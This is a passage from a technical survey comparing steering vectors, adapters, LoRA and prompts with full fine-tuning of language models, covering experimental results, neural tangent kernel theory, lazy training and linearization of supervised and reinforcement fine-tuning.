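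The first of these failures depends on the adapter being linear. If the adapter can apply a ReLU to the sum z = x + F(x), it can compute ReLU(z)/2, which equals F(x) for every x, and so match the fine-tuned model. The second failure depends on tuning only the weights after F. Changing the weights inside F might remove this failure, if F could then represent x itself.

With both kinds of change, the toy model can weight x and F(x) separately. This led Adila and colleagues to train LoRA and an adapter at the same time. At first the combination gained little because both parts learned nearly the same directions, so the researchers forced the adapter's output to be at right angles to LoRA's. They tested this constrained combination on three models and three benchmarks, against full fine-tuning, two sizes of LoRA, the adapter alone and unconstrained joint training. It was the best method in three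 of the nine model-benchmark pairs, by 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points, and tied for best in two. These results are weak evidence that the two kinds of change complement each other in practice.

### How close trained adapters come to full fine-tuning

For the main experiments, Adila and colleagues put an adapter after every block, which replaces h with

$$h + W_2\,\phi(W_1 h).$$

W₁ maps the activation down to r numbers, and W₂ maps them back up. In the main comparison, r is 8 and φ is the identity function, so the added vector is a linear function of h. This setup uses about 2.1 million trained numbers for Llama 3.1 8B, equal to 0.02–0.03% of the model's parameter count. The share is about 0.04% for the three smaller models.

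They trained Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B on six benchmarks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), Winogrande, ARC-Challenge (science questions), GSM8K, AQuA (algebra problems) and ListOps (nested list expressions to evaluate). They used validation data to choose one of five learning rates for each method. The table gives the average difference in accuracy from full fine-tuning, in percentage points, for the three smaller models.

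| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear adapter after every block | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| LoRA | −2.2 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| ReFT | −6.5 | −10.9 | −4.7 |
| One fixed vector per layer | −2.6 | −4.7 | −3.4 |

These averages agree with the individual accuracies to within 0.1 points, so the range of 0.2 to 0.9 points quoted earlier is a fair summary of this version of the results. Adila and colleagues give a range of 0.4 to 1.5 points in the abstract of the ICML 2026 version. On Llama 3.1 8B, the adapter beat full fine-tuning on BoolQ, Winogrande and ListOps by 0.7 to 1.9 points.

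The claim that the adapter consistently outperforms LoRA is less well supported. On Qwen 3 4B, LoRA beat both the adapter and full fine-tuning, though it trained about ten times as many parameters as the adapter. LoRA trailed on Gemma only because of ListOps, where it scored 12.2 points below full fine-tuning and its results varied widely between runs. On the other five benchmarks, LoRA averaged slightly above full fine-tuning and the adapter slightly below.

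The comparison with ReFT is hard to interpret for a different reason. Adila and colleagues gave ReFT the same number of parameters and used it at every layer, but ReFT edited only the last token of the prompt or a few tokens at each end of it. They acknowledge that their results don't fully separate the effect of where they intervened from the effect of how they intervened.

The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to ordinary steering. Adila and colleagues also trained a single constant vector per layer, and its accuracy was 2.6 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning in the three smaller models and 1.7 points below in Llama 3.1 8B. Letting the shift vary with the input raised accuracy by 2.4 to 4.0 points in the three smaller models. The gap can be much larger on a single task. On ListOps, Qwen 3 4B scored 77.1% with full fine-tuning, 74.0% with the adapter and 65.3% with the fixed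 vectors.

Two other small methods, LoFiT and JoLA, served as baselines for the fixed vectors. LoFiT adds trained vectors to the outputs of attention heads, and JoLA also learns which locations to edit. Both fell about nine points behind full fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B, mostly because they stayed near 50% on Winogrande, which is chance level for its two-option questions. On Qwen 3 4B, LoFiT did better than the fixed vectors, averaging 2.3 points behind full fine-tuning.

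The adapter also did well in less structured tasks. For instruction tuning, Adila and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 52,000 pairs of instructions and answers. They tested it with AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, with a correction for length. Full fine-tuning won 11.5% of the comparisons, a nonlinear adapter 11.3%, and the better of two LoRA settings 10.5%. A linear adapter and ReFT with the same budget as the adapters each won 11.0%. The standard errors are about half a point, so the differences are too small to rank the methods.

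They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on GSM8K with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The linear adapter raised accuracy from 10.2% to 84.3%, compared with 81.5% for LoRA. They did not run full fine-tuning, so this experiment shows that the adapter can learn the task, but not that it matches the result of training all the weights.

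The first-order formulas require the change to be small, but an adapter can be linear in h and still add a very large vector. The success of linear adapters is therefore not a direct test of the first-order analysis, although Adila and colleagues regard it as support. A direct test would measure the size of the trained shifts and the error of the formulas at that size.

The adapter is a trained function that computes a new vector for every token, so it is closer to a small additional layer than to a steering vector made by subtracting mean activations. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that such a steering vector would work as well. Similar accuracy is also weak evidence that the adapter matches fine-tuning. On Winogrande, the fully fine-tuned Gemma scored 51.4% and the one with the adapter 50.8%, but both scores are close to guessing. In the KL comparison described earlier, a linear function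 replaced the oracle only imperfectly. Adila and Cooper found that the oracle's vectors lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, but the function that picks the vector for each input may still be nonlinear. Adila and colleagues did not test the models on unrelated inputs, and they list side effects and changes in the kind of input among the open questions.

### How far a fixed vector can replace a full update

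The first-order formulas give the rate at which the error grows, but they don't tell us whether an ordinary fine-tuning update is small enough. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, converted finished LoRA updates into steering vectors, which makes it possible to check. They multiply an update by a strength s, so that s = 0 gives the base model and s = 1 the fine-tuned one. At layer ℓ, the activation is then

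$$h_\ell(x, s) \approx h_\ell(x, 0) + s\,\frac{\partial h_\ell}{\partial s}(x, 0).$$

The error is at most proportional to s² and to the curvature, meaning how fast the derivative changes as s grows. The derivative also depends on the input x, so Kunda and colleagues average it over many prompts to get one vector. For an update to W_d alone, this would turn the term (ΔW_d)m into ΔW_d times the average of m. The conversion is accurate only if the curvature is low and the derivative is similar across inputs.

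Researchers trained separate LoRA updates for three styles: answering through elaborate analogies, writing in bullet points, and using archaic, showy language. They then requested every combination of the styles and had classifiers check the answers. Adding the LoRA updates together produced the requested styles in 89.4% of checks in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 76.7% in Mistral 7B and 68.5% in Gemma 4 E2B. Vectors made from the same updates and added to the activations at all layers did so in 76.4%, 32.6% and 33.7% of checks, respectively. In Mistral, the rate for analogies was 77.5% with the combined updates and 0.3% with the vectors.

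These vectors had an average success rate of 42.6% across the three models when applied at a single layer, compared with 30.3% for the best other steering method. But in two of the three models they were poor substitutes for the weight updates they came from. Curvature and variation between inputs could both be responsible. Errors may also build up from layer to layer, since the vectors did better in Mistral when applied at one layer (40.7%) than at all layers.

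Kunda and colleagues also devised a way of merging the updates that penalizes both sources of error. It raised the success rate of the all-layer vectors to 81.2% in Qwen, but only to 35.4% in Mistral and 34.3% in Gemma.

### What happens as the strength grows

Xu and colleagues studied larger changes by varying the strength of steering vectors and weight updates alike. They wanted to separate a model's preference for a concept from its utility, by which they mean its ability to produce a coherent answer that fits the task. For each prompt q, they take two matching answers. If the prompt asks for a restaurant review, A⁺ might praise the food and A⁻ might complain about it. The two measures are

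$$\text{preference} = \log \frac{P(A^+ \mid q)}{P(A^- \mid q)}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log \frac{P(A^+ \mid q) + P(A^- \mid q)}{1 - P(A^+ \mid q) - P(A^- \mid q)}.$$

Preference and utility are both log-odds, so they share a scale. If the review that praises has probability 0.3 and the other has 0.1, preference is log 3, or 1.1, and utility is log(0.4/0.6), or −0.4. If stronger steering changes the probabilities to 0.09 and 0.01, preference rises to 2.2 and utility falls to −2.2. The model now favors praise more strongly but is less likely to write either review.

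This measure of usefulness is narrow because the formula counts only the two reference answers. A model that writes an excellent review in different words gets no credit for it. The split into preference and utility also assumes that the two are independent for a given prompt.

Xu and colleagues experimented on one layer each of the instruction-tuned models Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained the MLP's output matrix W_d directly ("local weight" tuning), trained a LoRA update to the same matrix, or added a vector to the residual stream. They then multiplied each change by a range of positive and negative strengths. The tasks were a test of psychopathic tendencies, open-ended questions about seeking power, and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering.

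The curves had similar shapes for all three kinds of change. Preference rose roughly linearly at small strengths, then leveled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions, although a small nonzero strength sometimes raised it slightly. Scaling up a weight update therefore damages a model in much the same way as scaling up a steering vector does.

To explain this, Xu and colleagues suppose that activations on ordinary inputs stay near a limited region of the space, which they call the activation manifold. Training has only taught the later layers to handle activations from that region. A small push along a concept's direction changes the preference and stays nearby, while a large one leaves the region, and the later layers process the result unreliably. They represent this with a factor that shrinks as the strength s moves away from some value s₀:

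$$D(s) = \left(1 + \frac{(s - s_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p},$$

with separate constants for positive and negative strengths. Preference is then (ks + c)D(s) + b, where k measures how far the push points along the preference direction. Utility has no term that grows with s and is simply c′D(s) + b′. With s₀ = 0, L = 100, p = 1, k = 1 and c = b = 0, preference is about 1 at strength 1, reaches 5 at strength 10, and drops back to 4 at strength 20. Over the same range, D falls from 0.99 to 0.5 and then to 0.2. Past a certain strength, more steering in this example lowers even the preference that it was meant to raise.

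The fitted formulas followed the measured curves closely, with R² above 0.95 in most cases (1 is a perfect fit). But the formulas have eight or nine adjustable constants and the curves are smooth, so many other formulas would probably fit as closely. Xu and colleagues did not measure how far the activations were from the supposed region, which would be a more direct test of the explanation.

They checked whether constants fitted on the training prompts could predict the curves on test prompts, and the results differed between vectors and weight updates. For preference on the AxBench concepts, R² was between 0.65 and 0.80 for the vectors and between −1.2 and −12.0 for local weight tuning. A negative R² means the prediction was worse than a flat line. LoRA was in between, with three of its four values below zero. The same formula fitted the weight-tuning curves well when they estimated new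 constants from the test prompts, so the curves kept their general shape but responded to strength differently.

The exact values are uncertain because each concept had only eight test prompts. The algebra gives reason to expect the difference, since only the weight updates shift the activations by an amount that varies with the input. Someone who tunes a vector's strength to match a fine-tuned model on one set of prompts may therefore need a different strength for the next set.

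## Does fine-tuning stay close to a linear approximation?

The first-order formulas for one MLP extend to a whole network. Let f(x; θ) be one output of the network, such as the score it gives to option A, for the input x and the weights θ. With θ₀ for the pretrained weights, the linearized model is

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output, not of the loss. The linearized model keeps this gradient at its pretrained value throughout training, so doubling the weight change exactly doubles the change in the output. A real network's output doesn't change in exact proportion to the weight change. For example, if the two-weight network f = uwx starts at u = w = 1, raising both weights by 0.1 gives an output of 1.21x, while the linearized model gives 1.2x. Raising both by 1 gives 4x, while the linearized model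 gives 3x.

If fine-tuning stays in the range where the linearized model is accurate, we can work out its result from the pretrained model and the training data.

### Training a linearized model

Suppose that the training inputs are x₁, …, xₙ, their targets are y₁, …, yₙ, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. The gradient of this loss with respect to the weights is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f_{\text{lin}}(x_i;\theta) - y_i\big)\,\nabla f(x_i;\theta_0).$$

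Every training step therefore adds multiples of the same n gradients to the weights. After any number of steps, the total weight change is Σ cᵢ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀) for some numbers cᵢ. Putting this into the formula for the linearized model gives

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = f(x;\theta_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i K(x, x_i), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0).$$

This is kernel regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs. The similarity K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. In the cautious model, training on the question about life savings also changes the answer to the one about the raffle ticket if K between the two questions is large, and leaves that answer unchanged if K is zero.

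When training fits every target, the numbers cᵢ solve n linear equations:

$$c = K^{-1}\big(y - f(X;\theta_0)\big).$$

Here K is the n-by-n matrix of similarities between training inputs, which must be invertible, and f(X; θ₀) lists the pretrained model's outputs on those inputs. With small steps, the model learns some patterns much sooner than others. The part of the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue μ shrinks as e^(−μt), where t is the training time. At t = 1, about 5% of that part remains if μ is 3, and about 90% remains if μ is 0.1.

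### What makes training lazy

A real network follows this theory only if its gradients barely change during training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls this lazy training and shows that it depends on the scale of the model's output. Suppose the two-weight network's output is α(uw − 1)x, which starts at zero, and the target at x = 1 is 3. With α = 1, both weights have to rise from 1 to 2. The gradient doubles, and the linearized model at the final weights gives 2 instead of 3. With α = 100, the weights have to rise only to about 1.015, and the linearized model gives 2.98.

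For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues derive a general condition. Training is lazy if

$$\kappa = \|f(\theta_0) - y\| \; \frac{\|D^2 f(\theta_0)\|}{\|D f(\theta_0)\|^2} \ll 1,$$

where Df is the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights and D²f is the second derivative. In words, κ is the distance to the target, times the curvature, divided by the square of the slope. It is 1.5 in the example with α = 1 and 0.015 with α = 100. A small κ is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary.

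κ also depends on the network's width. For a network with one hidden layer of m units, whose summed output is multiplied by a factor s, the average κ is at most of the order of 1/√m + 1/(ms). With 10,000 units and s = 1/√m, this bound is 0.02, so training is lazy. With s = 1/m, the bound is 1.01, which allows large changes in the gradients, so width alone does not guarantee lazy training.

The same two scalings determine how far the hidden activations move. Suppose training has to raise the output by 1, and only the hidden units change. With s = 1/√m, each of the 10,000 units' contributions to the output is multiplied by 0.01. If every unit changes by 0.01 in the helpful direction, the output rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. With s = 1/m, the multiplier is 0.0001, so every unit has to change by 1, which is 100 times as far. Jacot and colleagues observe the same thing in their infinitely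 wide networks, where the change in each hidden activation shrinks toward zero while the combined change remains significant. Small activation changes therefore don't prove that a model's behavior has changed little.

Jacot and colleagues studied fully connected networks with random starting weights, and scaled each layer by one over the square root of its width. They proved that as the width goes to infinity, the NTK approaches a fixed function and stays constant during training. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, let the multiplier on each layer's weights, the size of the starting weights and the learning rate each vary as a power of the width. They showed that if training is stable and changes the output at all, then in the infinite-width limit either the last hidden layer's activations change substantially, which is feature learning, or training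 is kernel regression with a fixed kernel, but not both.

The usual network setup leads to the fixed kernel. As the width n grows, the learning rate has to shrink like 1/n to keep training stable, and the hidden activations then stop changing. Yang and Hu propose the maximal update parametrization, which starts the output weights at a size of about 1/n instead of 1/√n and uses much larger steps for the hidden layers, so that every layer's weights change as much as they can without making training unstable. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimizers such as Adam, the usual choice for language models. With these optimizers, the fixed-kernel case becomes a nonlinear version of kernel regression, but the two kinds of limit remain separate.

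The theorems describe infinitely wide networks trained for a number of steps that doesn't grow with width. A network of ordinary size can learn features in the usual setup too, which matters a great deal in practice. When Chizat and colleagues trained a wide VGG-11, a convolutional network, to classify small photographs, it reached 89.7% test accuracy with normal training and 61.7% in the lazy regime. For a wide ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. The lazy versions also fit their training data poorly because their kernels had many very small eigenvalues, so some of the gap may reflect slow training.

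Pretraining a language model can't be lazy in this sense. Yang and Hu show that in the fixed-kernel limit, the last layer's features after pretraining are essentially those of the random starting network, so pretraining would be useless for later tasks. Fine-tuning, however, starts from features that already work. If the pretrained model's outputs are already close to the desired ones, the distance in the formula for κ is small, and training can be lazy.

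### Why lazy training does not give a constant shift

Laziness concerns how the output depends on the weights, while a steering vector depends on how the activation shift varies with the input. To connect them, we can linearize the activations at some layer:

$$h(x;\theta) \approx h(x;\theta_0) + J(x)\,\Delta\theta,$$

where Δθ is the weight change and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the activation's entries with respect to the weights. If these derivatives barely change during training, the formula is accurate. But J(x) still depends on x. Chizat and colleagues stress that a linearized neural network is linear in its weights and generally nonlinear in its input. A fixed steering vector can match the shift only if J(x)Δθ is nearly the same for every input of interest.

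Smaller weight changes make the linear approximation more accurate, but they don't make the activation shift more constant across inputs. In the two-weight example, the activation is uwx, where u and w are the weights and x is the input. Raising both weights from 1 to 1.01 increases the activation by 0.0201 at x = 1 and by 0.0603 at x = 3. The linearized formula gives 0.02 and 0.06, an error of about 0.5%. A fixed steering vector halfway between the two true shifts, 0.0402, is 100% too large at x = 1 and 33% too small at x = 3. If training raises the weights by only 0.001, the linearized formula's error falls to 0.05%, but a steering vector set halfway between the new shifts still has errors of 100% and 33%.

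Steering can also match a weight change that is too large for the linear approximation to be accurate. The one-unit MLP from the previous section outputs 6h² when its input h is positive. If h comes straight from a linear layer and equals 1, steering h by 4 has exactly the same effect as raising that layer's bias by 4, and both give an output of 150. The linearized model of the bias change gives 6 + 12 × 4 = 54. Laziness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for steering to match training.

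Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, give a formula that shows what else steering needs. Their model computes features φ(x) and multiplies them by a classifier matrix V. After a short period of training in the linear range, the features have changed by

$$\Delta\phi(x) = \eta \sum_i \Theta(x, x_i)\, V_0^\top \delta_i,$$

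where η is the learning rate, V₀ is the classifier at the start, δᵢ is the correct label minus the predicted probabilities for training input i, and Θ is the NTK of the features. The new input x enters only through Θ(x, xᵢ). If Θ were the same for every x, the change would be a single steering vector.

For a single linear layer φ = Wz + b applied to earlier activations z, Θ is the identity matrix multiplied by z(x)·z(xᵢ) + 1. The 1 comes from training the bias and contributes the same shift to every input. The dot product can also be nearly constant if the activations share a large common part. Suppose the training input has z = (10, 1). A new input with the same z gives 102, and one with z = (10, −1) gives 100, so the two receive almost the same shift. If the common part is 1 instead of 10, the two values are 3 and 1, so one input's shift is three times the other's. How well a fixed vector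 can replace lazy training at this layer therefore depends on how much the activations have in common across inputs, not on how small the weight change is.

Tomihari and Sato also found that the size of the classifier affects how far the features move. If V₀ doubles, the feature change in the formula doubles, but the change in the output quadruples, because the feature change is multiplied by V₀ again to give the output. The features then need to move only half as far to produce the same change in output. This helps explain why training the classifier first, which makes its weights larger, leads to smaller feature changes in later fine-tuning.

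Laziness is more useful for level 4 of the match. Suppose a trained copy and a steered copy of a model give the same outputs on some new training data, and both changes are small enough to leave the NTK unchanged. Further training to a perfect fit with squared loss then adds the same amount to both copies' outputs on every input x. That amount is K(x, X)K⁻¹(y − f(X)), where K(x, X) lists the similarities of x to the training inputs. In a linearized model, the effects of separate weight changes also add up, which is one reason to expect that weight task vectors can be combined. Neither result is guaranteed if the kernel changes.

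### Small classification tasks

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether fine-tuning a language model is lazy. The researchers used RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in blanks in text, with 16 or 64 training examples per class. They either put a new classifier on top of the model or added a prompt that turned the task into filling in a blank. For a film review, the prompt might be "It was ___", and the prediction depends on whether "great" or "terrible" gets the higher score.

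They expected the prompt to matter because it makes the task resemble what the model learned in pretraining. They prove that fine-tuning on a prompted task becomes lazy as the width grows, provided that wider pretrained models come ever closer to solving the task before any fine-tuning. This fits the formula for κ, where a smaller distance to the target favors lazy training. Adding a new classifier breaks the assumption, because the model then can't start close to the answer however wide it is.

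For each of 14 tasks, Malladi and colleagues drew five training sets and checked three conditions. First, kernel regression with the pretrained model's NTK had to reach at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Second, the linearized model, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Third, the kernel's entries had to change by less than twice their original size on average. With prompts, kernel regression consistently performed about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and eight tasks consistently met all three conditions.

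Five tasks consistently failed. The table compares them with SST-2, a sentiment task that passed. The results are for ordinary gradient descent with 64 examples per class. The last column gives what Malladi and colleagues suggest was wrong with the prompt.

| Task | Fine-tuning accuracy (%) | Kernel accuracy (%) | Suggested problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 89.7 | 89.2 | none |
| TREC (type of question) | 93.2 | 77.8 | the prompt is only a colon |
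| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 77.3 | 65.5 | the word "Maybe" makes the text ungrammatical |
| MNLI (the same, for varied texts) | 68.7 | 60.4 | same as SNLI |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 72.8 | 67.3 | many questions have no yes-or-no answer |
| MPQA (is an opinion positive?) | 84.8 | 81.2 | the prompt suits sentences, but the inputs are often one or two words |

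On QNLI and MPQA, kernel regression came fairly close to fine-tuning, but the linearized model often recovered less than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. A task can therefore have a good solution in the linear range that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't find. The learning rate may be the reason. The kernel could solve AG News, a news classification task, but fine-tuning with Adam didn't stay in the linear range. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the best-performing learning rate was too large for that, although a very small one could also have solved the task.

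Removing the prompt widened the gap between kernel regression and fine-tuning to as much as 16 points on tasks where it had been only 3 points. This supports their theory, but their test for lazy training was lenient. They chose the thresholds by hand, and a linearized model could pass by recovering only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, even though such a model approximates the fine-tuned one poorly. Passing the test is therefore a weaker result than a match at level 2.

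The theory also covers LoRA. If full fine-tuning with gradient descent is lazy, then LoRA with a high enough rank has nearly the same kernel and so learns nearly the same function. LoRA starts with two thin matrices, one random and one zero. The gradient for the zero matrix is a random projection of the full gradient, and random projections roughly preserve the inner products that make up the kernel.

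Kernel regression can be a useful substitute for fine-tuning even when it is imperfect. In *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure how much each training example helps a language model, which would normally require fine-tuning on a huge number of subsets of the data. They computed the NTK once and reused parts of that matrix for every subset. For this purpose, kernel regression has to give roughly the right accuracy for each subset, but its answers don't have to match the fine-tuned model's on every input.

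### Keeping the weights close to where they started

Another approach is to force fine-tuning into the linear range. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, so that moving away from the pretrained weights has a cost. With e₀ = ‖f(X; θ₀) − Y‖ for the pretrained model's error on the training data, they prove that after training time t

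$$\|\theta_t - \theta_0\| \le 2L\,e_0\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda},$$

and that the outputs of the penalized model and the linearized model on the training inputs differ by at most

$$2L^2 e_0\left(\frac{4L'e_0}{\lambda} + 1\right)\left(t - \frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\right).$$

L is the largest rate at which the outputs can change with the weights, and L′ is the corresponding rate for the gradients. The proof assumes squared loss, gradient descent with small steps and a constant λ. It also assumes L and L′ apply everywhere within some distance r of the pretrained weights. If λ is at least 2e₀L/r, the weights never leave this region and the bound holds throughout training. With a smaller λ, the bound holds only up to a certain time.

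The first bound, on the weight change, is the more useful. With a penalty it never exceeds 2Le₀/λ, though without one it grows in proportion to training time. The bound on the difference between the two models' outputs keeps growing as training continues, even with a very strong penalty, when it approaches 2L²e₀t rather than zero. It eventually becomes uninformative, because neither model's outputs end up farther from the targets than they started, so the two can never differ by more than 2e₀ on the training data. The theorem is therefore more informative about early training than about the finished model.

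The experiments fine-tuned RoBERTa-base using rank-8 LoRA, with cross-entropy loss and a variant of Adam, so the setup fell outside the theorem's assumptions. Training also switched off the penalty for weights where it would have worked against reducing the loss. The table gives results for CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and for SST-2. The divergence measures how much the fine-tuned model's predictions differ from those of its linearized counterpart.

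| Task | λ | Weight change | KL divergence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 79.7 |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 79.6 |
| CoLA | 50 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 74.6 |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6 |
| SST-2 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 0.58 | 92.4 |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 91.2 |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3 |

A moderate penalty brought the two models closer with almost no loss of accuracy. The strongest penalty lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on CoLA and 2.3 on SST-2. On SST-2, a weak penalty reduced the weight change by more than a third but slightly increased the divergence, so a smaller weight change did not always make the linearized model a better approximation.

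The remaining divergences are large for tasks with two possible answers. A divergence of 0.54 is about what results when one model gives an option a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.4, so that they choose different answers. The reported divergences are averages, and a few inputs may account for much of them. Still, the title's claim that linearization explains fine-tuning is stronger than these results justify.

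Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also used the NTK to forecast how well fine-tuning would go. They computed it from 32 training examples and took the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. When they trained the same layers on different tasks, losses tended to be higher on tasks with a larger ratio. But the ratio was a poor guide to which weights to train on a given task. For CoLA, it fell from 11,618 to 2,320 between two choices of weights, while accuracy differed by at most 0.1 points. The NTK may help predict how hard a task will be without predicting individual answers. Forecasting misalignment from the first gradient step likewise relies on early gradients remaining informative.

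### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning of larger models

RoBERTa-base is tiny by current standards, and a few dozen examples per class is very little training. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested released models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, for example to math problems, and rewards correct ones. For each fine-tuned model, they linearized the starting model and applied the actual weight change to the linearized version. They then measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the fine-tuned model and those of the linearized version.

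For four models trained with reinforcement learning, the divergence was between 0.04 and 0.13. For two models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating written answers, it was 12.7 and 17.9. One pair, both trained from Qwen3-8B-Base, had divergences of 0.042 after reinforcement learning and 17.9 after supervised fine-tuning. By this measure, the linearized versions of the supervised models are worse than guessing uniformly among the roughly 150,000 tokens in a Qwen model's vocabulary, which would give a divergence of at most about 11.9.

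This contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because these are finished models from different projects, with different data, learning rates and amounts of training, any of which could affect how far the weights moved. It would also help to know the divergence between each reinforcement-trained model and its own starting model. If training changed most next-token probabilities only slightly, even a linearized model that captured little of the change would have a low divergence from the trained model.

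The number of changed weights doesn't seem to explain the contrast. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B-Base left 69.5% of the weights unchanged, compared with 79.9% for reinforcement learning, yet the divergences differ by a factor of more than 400.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared NTKs before and after training in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 256 examples and the gradients of the MLP layers. Reinforcement learning left most kernel entries nearly unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed many of them greatly. This result agrees with the divergences and makes it less likely that they are due to the particular released models.

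Malladi and colleagues often found lazy behavior in supervised fine-tuning, but they trained a small model on a few examples of tasks that it could nearly do already. The supervised models that Nguyen and colleagues tested had learned to write long chains of reasoning, which is a much larger change. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and we can't predict whether training will be lazy just from knowing that it is supervised fine-tuning.

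Reinforcement learning can also take a model outside the linear range. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct only on math problems that were hard for it, and extended the training from 512 to 2,048 steps. The linearized model became less accurate as training went on. Over the same period, the trained model learned to solve more problems that the original had never solved in many attempts, but forgot how to solve some easier ones. Predictions from a linearized model might therefore miss both the new abilities and the losses that result from a long run.

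Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, report a different kind of linearity. They saved models at many points during training and fitted a straight line over time to each weight and to the log-probabilities of tokens in fixed texts. Across twelve reinforcement learning runs, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, the median R² was 0.73 to 0.87 for weights and 0.73 to 0.84 for tokens. In a supervised run, it was 0.43 for weights and 0.34 for tokens. The comparison between the two methods is weak because the supervised run used a learning rate of 0.001, at least 100 times those listed for the reinforcement learning runs.

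Training can follow a straight path over time without the linearized model being accurate, and vice versa. In lazy training, the linearized model is accurate, but with squared loss the outputs usually change more slowly as they approach the target. With an eigenvalue of 1, they cover 63% of the distance by time 1 and 86% by time 2. If both weights in the two-weight network grow steadily as 1 + t, the weights follow a straight line, but the output (1 + t)²x curves away from its linearization. When weights and outputs both follow exactly straight lines, the linearized model is exact along that path for those inputs. An R² of about 0.8 suggests something close to this, but the errors could still be sizable.

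The trends were regular enough to predict some further training. Wang, Liu and colleagues extended the line through the weights at steps 0 and 300, and accuracy on a set of competition math problems rose until about step 900, then fell. They also extrapolated the scores that two saved models gave to each token, which changes the output without creating new weights. This gave an average accuracy of 46.7% on four benchmarks, compared with 44.8% for actual continued training. The difference also means that the extrapolation didn't reproduce the model that continued training produced.

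One of their measurements bears directly on steering. If training changes a layer's weights by ΔW and its input by Δx, the output of the layer changes by

$$\Delta W\,x + W\,\Delta x + \Delta W\,\Delta x.$$

In a representative layer, the middle term accounted for most of the change and the last was very small, so most of the shift came from earlier layers and passed through nearly unchanged weights. Steering an earlier layer also shifts the input to later layers, but to match the training it would have to supply the right Δx for each input.

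None of these results establishes how much Δx varies between inputs. Nguyen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the models' activations less than supervised fine-tuning did. However, they subtracted the average activation from each set before comparing the main directions in which the activations vary and the amount of variation along them. If training had added the same vector to every activation, this subtraction would have removed it. Their low scores for reinforcement learning are therefore compatible with a constant shift of any size, including one that a steering vector could reproduce exactly.

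## Can a prompt be rewritten as a weight update?

A prompt is harder to compare with training than a steering vector is, because later tokens copy information from the prompt in every attention layer, whereas a steering vector is added in one place. Even so, *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that for any single token, a change to the MLP weights can replace the prompt exactly.

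### One token, one patch

Consider a block in which the attention output goes straight into the MLP, with nothing passing around it. For the token we care about, the query, let a be the attention output when the prompt is absent and a + δ the output when it is present. The MLP first multiplies its input by a matrix W, and everything it does afterwards depends on the input only through that product. To replace the prompt, we therefore need a matrix M such that

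$$(W + M)\,a = W(a + \delta), \qquad \text{which means} \qquad Ma = W\delta.$$

One solution is

$$M = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}.$$

Multiplying M by a gives Wδ, because aᵀa = ‖a‖². The formula works whenever a is nonzero, and M is a rank-one update like those discussed earlier.

Many other matrices work, since we can add to M any matrix that maps a to zero. Dherin and colleagues choose the one with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). Each row of M must have a fixed dot product with a, and the shortest vector with a given dot product is a multiple of a. Making every row as short as possible therefore minimizes the norm and gives the formula above. This choice also leaves the layer's output unchanged for any activation at right angles to a.

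Suppose that W is the identity matrix, a = (2, 0) and δ = (0, 1). Then

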